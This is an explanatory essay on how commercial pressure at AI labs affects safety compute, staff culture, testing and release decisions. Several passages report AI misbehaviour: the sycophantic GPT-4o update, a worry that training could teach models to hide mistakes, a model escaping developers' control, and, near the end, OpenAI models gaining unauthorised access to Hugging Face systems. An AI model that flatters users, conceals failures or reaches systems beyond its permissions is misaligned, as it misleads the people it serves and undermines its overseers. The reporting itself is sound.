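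Anthropic posted its own refutation that month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Publishing the date suggests that Anthropic cared who was first. OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time and Anthropic was about to list its shares, but there is no public evidence that either timed its result for investors.

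Few customers wanted a faster way to solve 3-SAT, so this contest probably encouraged more ambitious research than a contest over chatbots would have. But a proof shows only a model's best result. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with a company's accounts would also want to know how often it had been confidently wrong.

### Who gets the chips

Demos, products and research all need computing power, and a chip that is running an experiment can't serve a customer. Suppose, for example, that a safety team of 25 people wants 10,000 chips for a year, and that the lab could rent out each chip for $2 an hour. The lab would give up about $175 million in rent, or $7 million per team member. Costs of this size would explain why a lab can be generous with salaries and still refuse a researcher's request for chips.

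At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. Ten current and former employees interviewed for *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from the Financial Times) said that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers who worked on anything else often had their requests refused or received too few credits to find out whether an idea worked. Even the image and video teams felt neglected.

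Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after seven years because he wanted to do research that was hard to do there. He was interested in models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more staff and computing power. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, reportedly disagreed with his approach and thought OpenAI's existing language models were more promising. The dispute was therefore partly scientific, since even a lab with no products would have had to choose between the two ideas.

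Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that exploratory work had lost out. He said long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and included hundreds of projects that staff had started themselves. Earlier figures make this plausible. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users.

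But most research on the next language model would count as research and development, and Chen could reasonably call a lot of it long-term. Both he and the unhappy researchers could be right, because OpenAI could spend most of its computing power on research while making it very difficult to study anything except language models.

### The promise to the superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over those four years.

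*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that amount. Its regular budget was far smaller, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between the quarterly budget meetings. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs.

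The size of the shortfall is hard to calculate because the promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most at the end. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which was bound to become a smaller share of the total as the company grew.

The New Yorker later reported, in a passage reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher said most of this came from the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers thought OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

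If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled since July 2023, 1% to 2% of it would equal 2% to 4% of the original amount. On a generous reading, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the original amount over four years, or 5% a year if spread evenly, so the team was getting perhaps half of its share. Most people probably took the promise to mean 20% at any given time, and by that measure the team was getting a tenth to a fifth. OpenAI might have kept the promise by providing most of the computing power in the final years, but it closed the team after ten months.

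There are two plausible explanations for the refusals. One is that the team lost Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage became worse after the team lost him, the only member with enough influence to argue for more chips. A sixth said there had been a shortage from the start. The other explanation is that OpenAI was also short of chips for customers. Also in November, it stopped accepting new ChatGPT subscribers because it couldn't serve them all, so even a well-connected safety team might have struggled to get more chips that winter.

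Leike told The New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool." When he complained to Murati about the missing chips, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is right, the promise worked rather like a demo, persuading talented people to join or stay at OpenAI by offering something the company could not deliver.

### The "code red"

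On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over the threat from Google's Gemini 3. Google had declared one over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025). Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to delay other work, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, reported that the delayed agents were for health and shopping. Newsday reported that Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal.

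The list of delays included advertising, which would have brought in money, so Altman seems to have thought that keeping ChatGPT's users was more urgent than raising revenue as soon as possible. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that the company's real advantage was now its hundreds of millions of users rather than the quality of its models. If investors agree with her, researchers who can get people to use ChatGPT more often will be very valuable to OpenAI, even when their work has little scientific interest.

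A week later, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the code red as a way to speed up improvements in particular areas of the models and said that new releases would come soon (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days after that. Most of the work on a new model takes much longer than ten days, so the memo could have affected GPT-5.2's final preparation and release date, but hardly the research behind it. The memo would have affected research more slowly, by showing people who had to put their own projects aside in December which projects their managers considered essential.

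### Do products lead away from AGI?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2024 that OpenAI had probably delayed AGI by five to ten years. He thought its success had led the labs to stop publishing their best research, and that language models had drawn people and money away from other ideas. Acting on a similar worry, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. He said in 2025 that its $3 billion went further than people assumed because its larger rivals had to spend so much on serving customers.

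Many people at the big labs see products as the way to get to AGI. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that building AGI might take up to $10 billion worth of hardware, far more than donors had ever given OpenAI. Chen argues that selling models also speeds up research because users quickly reveal the models' flaws. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, strengthen the case because a lab can sell them to other companies and also give them to its own researchers, who then run more experiments.

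Recent figures support the claim that revenue can pay for research. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI reportedly earned $4.3 billion and spent $6.7 billion on research and development, so investors had to cover much of the cost. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Anthropic had a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026.

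Mowshowitz thinks the lab has committed about $800 billion to computing power. Spread over ten years, that would cost $80 billion a year, two and a half times the lab's annualized revenue from the first half of 2026. Revenue gives a lab more money for research, but managers who have already promised to buy the chips need the next model to sell, so the lab has less freedom to choose what to research.

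Whether this slows AGI down depends on whether language models can lead to it. If they can, a better coding agent is a step towards AGI as well as a better product. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are strong evidence that language models can produce important new ideas, and they make Pachocki's choice look better than it did in January. But they don't show what Tworek's project would have found with the same number of chips, and researchers at every large lab face similar pressure to work on what already sells.

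OpenAI's history also suggests that products only partly explain why researchers choose scale over exotic ideas. Sidor was already recommending scale when the company had nothing to sell. Researchers with a deadline and a large computer may prefer to scale up a method that works, whoever funds them.

### The safety work that sells

Selling products gives labs a reason to do safety work on failures that customers can see. A company that pays for a coding agent will complain if the agent deletes its files or falsely reports that a broken program passed its tests, so research on reliability helps sales. Labs also protect themselves from lawsuits and bad publicity with filters that stop a model from writing malware or explaining how to make a weapon. When OpenAI announced its superalignment team, it treated this kind of work as separate from the team's job, which was to study models that did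 not exist yet.

Safety research and commercially useful research can overlap. Goldman (2024) notes in *Exodus at OpenAI* that researchers who were mainly worried about AGI had produced some of the most effective ways to control existing models. Human feedback is an example. Nobody could have been sure in advance that it would help sell chatbots, so a lab that funded only safety research with an obvious use in its next product might have missed it.

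Commercial pressure gives researchers much less reason to study whether a model would deceive its developers, or how people could control one far more capable than themselves. Customers don't see this work, and a worrying result may delay a launch that the company needs. Companies have sometimes shortened safety tests to meet launch dates. Competition may even lead researchers to hide a problem by accident, if they train a model until customers stop noticing its mistakes and don't check whether it has just become better at concealing them.

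Some safety work also conflicts with what makes a product successful. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how its models should behave and moved to Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her departure told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. A more personal chatbot is likely to keep more of its users, and some of them will become attached to it. Anthropic also sells a chatbot, so she was evidently still willing to work for a company with products.

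Coding agents could make the division of chips even more important for safety. The superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast amount of computing power. As agents take over more of a lab's research, the amount of research a safety team can do will depend less on its headcount and more on how many chips it can use. A lab could then cut most of its safety research by taking away chips, even if it kept all its safety researchers.

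## How does a lab's culture shape who stays and who is heard?

A safety team with plenty of computing power can still fail if nobody acts on its findings. A lab might release a dangerous model even if most of its employees privately want to hold it back. Ordinary hiring, secrecy and fear of losing a job can be enough to cause this, even if nobody lies or plots.

### Why worried staff may change nothing

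People who fear a catastrophe from AI may never join a lab, and those who do may leave sooner than their colleagues. In a hypothetical example, a lab recruits from a field in which 30% of able researchers are very worried. If half of the worried researchers refuse to apply, the worried share of new recruits will be about 18%. If 30% of the worried recruits then leave each year, compared with 15% of the others, the worried share of that intake will fall to about 13% after two years. That is less than half the share in the field, even though the lab has not rejected or fired anyone.

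The OpenAI researcher who thinks most colleagues see their work as just a job has described a similar pattern there. Many people who worry about existential risk decline to join. Others join, find it stressful and leave, usually because they feel sidelined. At the time, the researcher knew of only one person OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such fears, and the circumstances were complicated. OpenAI has since fired several safety researchers, who said the firings would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

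Some readers of the researcher's account replied that a company that sidelines worried people is filtering them out, whether or not it means to. That is fair, and it means a rule against retaliation is not a full remedy, because managers can still ignore critics the company isn't allowed to fire.

Secrecy can also keep evidence of a danger, such as a worrying test result, from colleagues who might have objected to a launch. The labs have good reasons for it, though. Vendrov (2026) recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* that an FBI agent once told the company's staff that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting them. Calvin French-Owen (2025), who spent a year at OpenAI as an engineer, writes in *Reflections on OpenAI* that staff there used separate chat workspaces with different permissions.

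A separate safety team is easy to isolate. Moving its members in with other researchers brings them closer to decisions, but they may then report to managers who have a launch to deliver. OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times reported that in the same month OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

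An employee who does know about a danger must still decide whether to be the only one who refuses to work on the launch. Suppose an engineer would give up $300,000 to delay it. Refusing alone has a 2% chance of causing the delay, since the lab can find a replacement, and a 50% chance of costing the engineer $500,000 in unvested equity. The expected loss is $250,000 and the expected benefit is worth $6,000 to the engineer, so they do the work.

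Suppose twenty such engineers agree to refuse, but only if all of them do. If this gives an 80% chance of a delay and a 5% chance that each loses the equity, each expects to lose $25,000 in exchange for a chance of delay they value at $240,000. They would now refuse, even though their values haven't changed.

Such a pact is hard to arrange, partly because even suggesting one is risky. OpenAI's staff managed something like it in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave after the board dismissed Altman. Fast Company Middle East noted that Jan Leike of the superalignment team was not among them. Signing was fairly safe, though, because Microsoft had promised jobs to anyone who left. The staff also had a financial reason to sign, since they risked losing a planned sale of their shares if the company collapsed. An engineer who wants to delay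 a model usually has no promise of another job.

Many employees may need no pressure to support a release they consider dangerous, because they sincerely accept the "better us than them" argument. An outsider can't easily tell whether a quiet workforce is frightened or persuaded. Anyone who finds no evidence of obvious filtering can always suggest a subtler kind, so the filtering theory has to be checked against what people at particular labs report.

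### OpenAI

Many worried staff left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there until that April, told Goldman in August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He didn't think the people who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up."

Leike said publicly that he left after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its main priorities for some time. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products," according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, and John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic that August, said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. Kokotajlo suspected that most of those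 who left shared his view that OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

Some departures probably had little to do with safety. French-Owen would attribute about 70% of the departures among OpenAI's leaders to how much their jobs had changed as the company grew. Even so, when a group loses nearly half its members in a few months, people being tired of their jobs is usually not the only reason. The departures continued when Miles Brundage, who advised on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and Lilian Weng, a safety lead, left in November, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

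Growth reduced the group's share of staff even more than the departures did. When French-Owen joined in May 2024, OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees, and a year later it had more than 3,000. Thirty people would be about 3% of the smaller company and 1% of the larger one, while sixteen would be about 0.5% of the larger one. OpenAI may have hired replacements, but it would have needed about 75 new people to bring the group back to 3%.

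After a year at OpenAI, French-Owen had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. David Robinson, who resigned in 2026 and called the culture "broken," counted himself among the longest-serving employees after three and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). If a company doubles in size every year, at most about 9% of its staff can have been there for three and a half years, even if nobody leaves.

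The researcher who described worried colleagues leaving thinks such growth inevitably splits a company, because recruits from Google or Amazon bring their old habits and group together with others from the same employer. French-Owen noticed this with engineers from Meta, and parts of OpenAI's software resembled Meta's. He also thought people who had worked at OpenAI longer were more likely to see it as a research lab or a nonprofit working for the public good. A newcomer who has only known a company with hundreds of millions of users may find it odd to hold back a product.

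French-Owen found more safety work at OpenAI than he thought its critics would expect, though OpenAI published little of it. Many people worked on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, and fewer on whether a model might seek power or improve itself uncontrollably. Counts of safety staff therefore depend heavily on the definition. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, counted about 200 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI. Kokotajlo's figure of 16 covered a much narrower group.

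People can neglect long-term safety research even if nobody forbids it. OpenAI's researchers choose many of their own projects, and French-Owen observed that they probably won't work on a problem they consider boring or already solved. The researcher quoted above expects fewer promotions and less respect for doing long-term alignment work. Their colleagues like safety research that also makes models more capable, and are confused by the idea that safety research might be better without that effect. OpenAI also rewards people more for putting something into use than for publishing a paper.

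People who have worked at OpenAI give conflicting accounts of whether it censors research. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI's risks, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Another researcher had never met such resistance, but a third person had met it on several projects, and the researcher accepted that there had probably been a number of real cases. OpenAI said that it considered rigorous debate about AI's risks crucial.

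Political donations give some indication of what staff want when their managers aren't choosing. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI workers' donations differed from their leaders' and favored the side Anthropic supports. Donors may not be typical employees, and donating to a candidate is easier than objecting to a launch, but this is some evidence that the company's politics are not simply those of its staff.

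### Anthropic

Anthropic has grown even faster. When Ivan Vendrov joined in late 2022, about forty people worked in its office. The company now has more than 5,000 staff, so if those forty were most of the company, it has doubled about every seven months.

Anthropic also started with more shared beliefs than OpenAI, because many of its early staff came from the AI safety community and effective altruism. Amodei works hard to preserve those beliefs. He estimated in February 2026 that he spent at least a third of his time on the company's culture, Fortune reported, and he gives the whole staff a long talk twice a month.

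Vendrov describes how such a culture felt to a junior employee. A recruiter asked whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, as the founders had, and he couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. At lunch, someone said that everybody was there because they worried about existential risk. A colleague replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause the conversation moved on.

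Vendrov soon doubted that Anthropic's alignment methods would work on much more powerful systems. The plan to earn revenue from uses such as automated customer support also bored him. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he could never win the arguments, so he kept his doubts to himself. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested he work longer hours to fit them in too.

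Vendrov distrusted his own objections because clever, well-meaning people disagreed with him. Nobody silenced him, and the people who disagreed may have been right. He was writing from memory about a few months in a much smaller company, and he warns that intense moments are the easiest to remember. Still, his experience resembles that of Zarkesh, who found biases especially hard to notice among intelligent colleagues who shared them.

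Anthropic now reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that one candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question could discourage people who mainly want money, but candidates discuss it online and some pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching, so many will know what to say. The question may also reward agreement with the company's view of itself. One hiring manager told an unsuccessful candidate that the culture interview was partly a test of whether they were "ready for the cult," according to the Washington Post extracts on Slashdot.

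Some employees disagree with the company openly. When Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Few companies would tolerate this from a senior manager. But there is no public evidence that staff criticism led Anthropic to delay its next training run.

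Anthropic's relations with outside critics have worsened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that people who build such a dangerous technology because they think they can't stop the race have an even greater duty to try to change those circumstances.

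An Anthropic spokesperson replied with the "race to the top" argument and said that the company remained true to its vision. Adler's remark is limited evidence because it describes only people he knows. But the quarrel could affect debate inside the company. Many early employees had friends in the safety movement who could tell them when Anthropic seemed to be going wrong. Thousands of newer staff probably have no such friends, and employees who do may start to dismiss those friends as hostile.

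### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team was growing while OpenAI's was shrinking. The team reported in August 2024, the same month as Kokotajlo's count, that it had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year. The figures are self-reported and don't measure how often the company took the team's advice.

Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had made it harder to publish, and could hold back papers on generative AI that it considered strategic for six months. One employee said it had stopped research that showed Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. Scientists who care most about publishing are likely to leave such a lab first, and they may also be the people most willing to release an embarrassing result.

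According to The Information, Tijmen Blankevoort, who had worked on Meta's Llama models, wrote in an essay when he left in 2025 that fear of layoffs had spread through an AI division of more than 2,000 people. He said most of them didn't know what their mission was. Staff without a mission have little reason to rush towards AGI, but they also have little reason to object to a launch if they fear for their jobs. Zuckerberg has since reorganised Meta's AI work around his superintelligence lab, so the essay may be out of date.

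Olson counted only two or three people working full-time on safety at xAI. Former employees told The Verge in early 2026 that the company had effectively abandoned safety work, and one said that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship. The small size of the team makes their account easier to believe, though former staff may have grievances. Olson counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, across xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

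### The cost of being called a doomer

Status can influence researchers before they apply for a job. Sun told 80,000 Hours that the insult "doomer" suggests someone pessimistic, passive and suspicious of technology, the sort of person who would have prevented the Industrial Revolution. A 22-year-old choosing between two research teams may have no firm view on AI's risks but will probably care what friends think of the choice.

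The word also weakens arguments for caution, because people can dismiss a warning by labeling the person who gave it, without checking whether the warning is true. Sun says the word has been very effective in Washington, where some investors and officials on the right have linked AI safety to "woke" politics. Sun worries more about people in policy and journalism than about technical researchers, because policy and journalism jobs pay less and offer less support.

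In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei tells readers to avoid "doomerism," though he has put the chance of disaster at 20% or more. He defines doomerism as believing that doom is inevitable or, more broadly, thinking about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way. He blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

This is a reasonable standard for public debate, but it could be hard for an employee to meet. The best evidence that a model is dangerous may not exist until after an accident. A researcher who has only a bad feeling and a few odd test results could keep quiet to avoid sounding like a doomer, especially if the company's leader dislikes doomers.

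### Does believing in AGI make a lab more careful?

When Leike left OpenAI, he urged his former colleagues to "feel the AGI" and to act with the seriousness their work deserved. He evidently thought people who truly expected AGI would take more care.

An episode from OpenAI's early years supports him. In 2019 Amodei's safety team held up negotiations over Microsoft's $1 billion investment for several months because it feared that GPT-3 might reach AGI, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. People who didn't believe in AGI would have had no reason to wait. GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI, and a former executive later compared the safety team to a priesthood. A careful lab probably can't avoid false alarms like this, but colleagues who have been through one may be less patient with the next.

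Kokotajlo thought that the majority's opinion and people's incentives together shaped which views seemed reasonable at a lab, so he was not surprised that each company decided humanity would benefit if that company won the race. A former Anthropic employee described the attitude there to the Washington Post: "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power." In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson similarly argues that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

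These accounts involve two separate beliefs, that AGI could be catastrophic and that one's own lab must build it first. The first gives people a reason to spend money and time on precautions, but those who also hold the second will resist any precaution that might make the lab lose its lead. Mowshowitz reports that critics of Anthropic have used its remark that "you can't do safety from second place" against it, and that Amodei has conceded the company could have handled that better.

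If a lab's staff hold both beliefs, they should accept losing money more readily than losing position. Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly safety decisions partly fits this. Two of them, strict filters against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to companies based in China, cost revenue but need not slow research. Another, the delay of a model called Mythos, fits less well because a delay can lose a lab its position as well as sales.

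On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. That promise is easiest to keep while Anthropic is among the leading labs. If a rival moved clearly ahead, the employees who most fear a badly run AGI would have the strongest reason to keep the promise, because rushing could make Anthropic's own systems unsafe. They would also have the strongest reason to break it, because the rival might reach AGI first and run it badly.

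## Have incentives changed what labs test and release?

Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary will be easier to judge once it becomes hard to keep. Labs have faced similar choices since 2022. They have sometimes shortened tests or loosened their own rules under pressure from a rival or a launch date, and sometimes held a model back to their own disadvantage. Outsiders know much more about some of these decisions than others, and nearly all the decisions have more than one plausible explanation.

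### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, where Google planned to show its own AI products. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework.

The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI's leaders set the May launch date and that testers squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three anonymous sources.

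A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests. In April, he had agreed on a fallback plan with Mira Murati and other leaders: if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in several cities so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

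Under the fallback plan, a bad result would have changed which model OpenAI launched, but not the launch date. That may have been reasonable for GPT-4o, since staff expected it to pass and OpenAI held back some of its multimedia features for more safety work. OpenAI's report on the model rated its overall risk as "medium", which the framework allowed, but the company didn't publish the report until August, almost three months after the launch.

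Inexperience probably explains part of the rush, since nobody had run the process before. The preparedness team's representative said his colleagues had agreed not to run it that way again, and a spokesperson said OpenAI would allow more time in future. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, thought the problem was older. He had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates.

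### From months to days

Testers complained again eleven months later. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report, based on accounts from eight people familiar with the work, that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A current tester thought the company should be growing more cautious as its models improved. OpenAI released its next major model, o3, five days after the report.

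The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair. OpenAI finished GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor and released few large models. By 2025 it was releasing several a year, many of them similar to one another, and it had automated some of the tests. A shorter test isn't necessarily worse if a computer can do in an afternoon what took a team a month.

Automation helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A tester with five days can run every planned test and still have no time to look for other dangers.

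The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had cut back on an expensive test in which researchers give a model extra training to find out how much harm a determined user could do with it. OpenAI had committed to running this test, but had done so only to a limited extent and with older models. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, said "the public deserves to know" if the company was not keeping its commitment, according to Outsource Accelerator.

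Other former staff objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and then released a different version. If a checkpoint is far below a dangerous threshold and little training remains, the final model is probably safe too, but if the checkpoint is just below the threshold, a few more weeks of training could push it past the threshold. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

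### The flattering update

Later that month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter its users and agree with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account of what had happened.

OpenAI launched the new version after standard tests looked good and people in a small trial liked it, even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company later called this the wrong decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes its admission that it had discussed the risk of flattery "for a while" but had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked it.

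More time might not have helped here. The people who approved the launch had figures showing that users liked the model, and the only evidence against it was a few testers' impressions. They could also have measured flattery, since researchers at Anthropic had published ways to do so in 2023.

Commercial incentives may have affected training more than the launch decision. OpenAI had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and people often give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them. A company that wants satisfied users can therefore produce a flattering model even if nobody hurries or ignores a known danger. OpenAI deserves some credit for its frank account, though users had already found the problem by then.

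### A late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, the same day that OpenAI launched a very popular image generator. Google didn't publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until 16 April. Critics complained that the six-page card contained few details about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the promises about openness it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before.

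Google replied that it had tested the model before releasing it. It had labelled the release "experimental" and planned to publish a model card when the model became generally available. But it opened the model to free users within days, so the label made little practical difference to them.

The delay doesn't show that Google skipped any tests. Outsiders don't know who approved the release, or whether anyone at the company asked to wait. Writing up results takes skilled people's time and attracts few customers, so it is easy to postpone when a rival is launching products. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, and xAI published its model card for Grok 4 about six weeks after the launch. Since three companies with very different cultures published their safety reports late or not at all, competition seems a better explanation than the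 habits of any one of them.

### Rules that depend on rivals

A lab can also change its own rules on how much testing it must do. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, a few days after the Financial Times report. According to Fortune (2025), the company stopped assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would instead address that risk through its terms of service. It also said it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

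OpenAI said it would use this exception only if it confirmed that the overall danger had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning makes some sense for misuse, because one more model adds less harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. It doesn't work for a model that might escape its developers' control, because two such models are more dangerous than one. The exception also lets the least careful lab lower the standard for everyone else.

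Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when Amodei and the board approved the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the company's promise to pause on its own. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that it often could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model was dangerous, and that governments had done less than it had hoped and had become more interested in economic competition. It added that some of the security its higher safety levels required might be impossible for any company without a government's help.

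TIME reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. A lab with this policy would therefore have no duty to wait if it were behind, or once the delay let another lab overtake it. This is close to the race model, in which the size of a team's lead limits how much safety it can choose.

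Money was at stake, as Anthropic had announced a $30 billion fundraising round less than two weeks earlier. But in the same week it refused the US defence department's demand to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk, so it wasn't simply giving in to whoever was paying. It may have sincerely concluded that it couldn't keep its old promise to pause. Still, such a promise is only useful when pausing would hurt the company's business, and Anthropic withdrew it as that point came closer.

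Labs can't rewrite the rules that are set by law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the European Union's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which goes beyond the law in places. If competition increases, OpenAI can most easily weaken the parts that the law doesn't require.

### Anthropic's first Claude and Claude Mythos

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022. Its leaders decided not to release it, partly to do more safety testing and partly because they feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

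Being first might have been worth billions of dollars to Anthropic, which makes this perhaps the most expensive example of restraint by any lab, but nobody knew that at the time. The company was small, had little experience running a product, and had raised $580 million that spring, so it did not urgently need customers. Restraint was easier then than it would be in 2026, when Anthropic had enormous computing bills.

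The decision also did not prevent a race. Anthropic's founders could reasonably have concluded that if they held back, somebody else would go first and take the market. If they did conclude that, they may have become less likely to hold back again.

In April 2026 Anthropic again held back a model, Claude Mythos, because it could find serious security flaws in widely used software. The company offered it only to about 50 organisations, many of which maintain such software. This gave them time to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

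The limited release had commercial advantages too. Parekh puts the preview price at $125 per million output tokens (the pieces of words that a model writes), about three times what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for their best public models that November. A large model takes many chips to run, so serving fewer customers saves chips. Limiting access also makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on its outputs. But a company that only wanted to save chips could have sold access to the highest bidders. Anthropic chose customers who could reduce the danger, which suggests that safety was a large part of the reason for the limited release.

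Later in 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks. It said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026). Most of the other recent pauses followed a safety incident.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model the company trained to work on hard problems for a long time. A small number of staff used it and saw new kinds of failure that the usual pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access and used what it had learned to design better tests.

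That month, OpenAI models also gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and it delayed the release.

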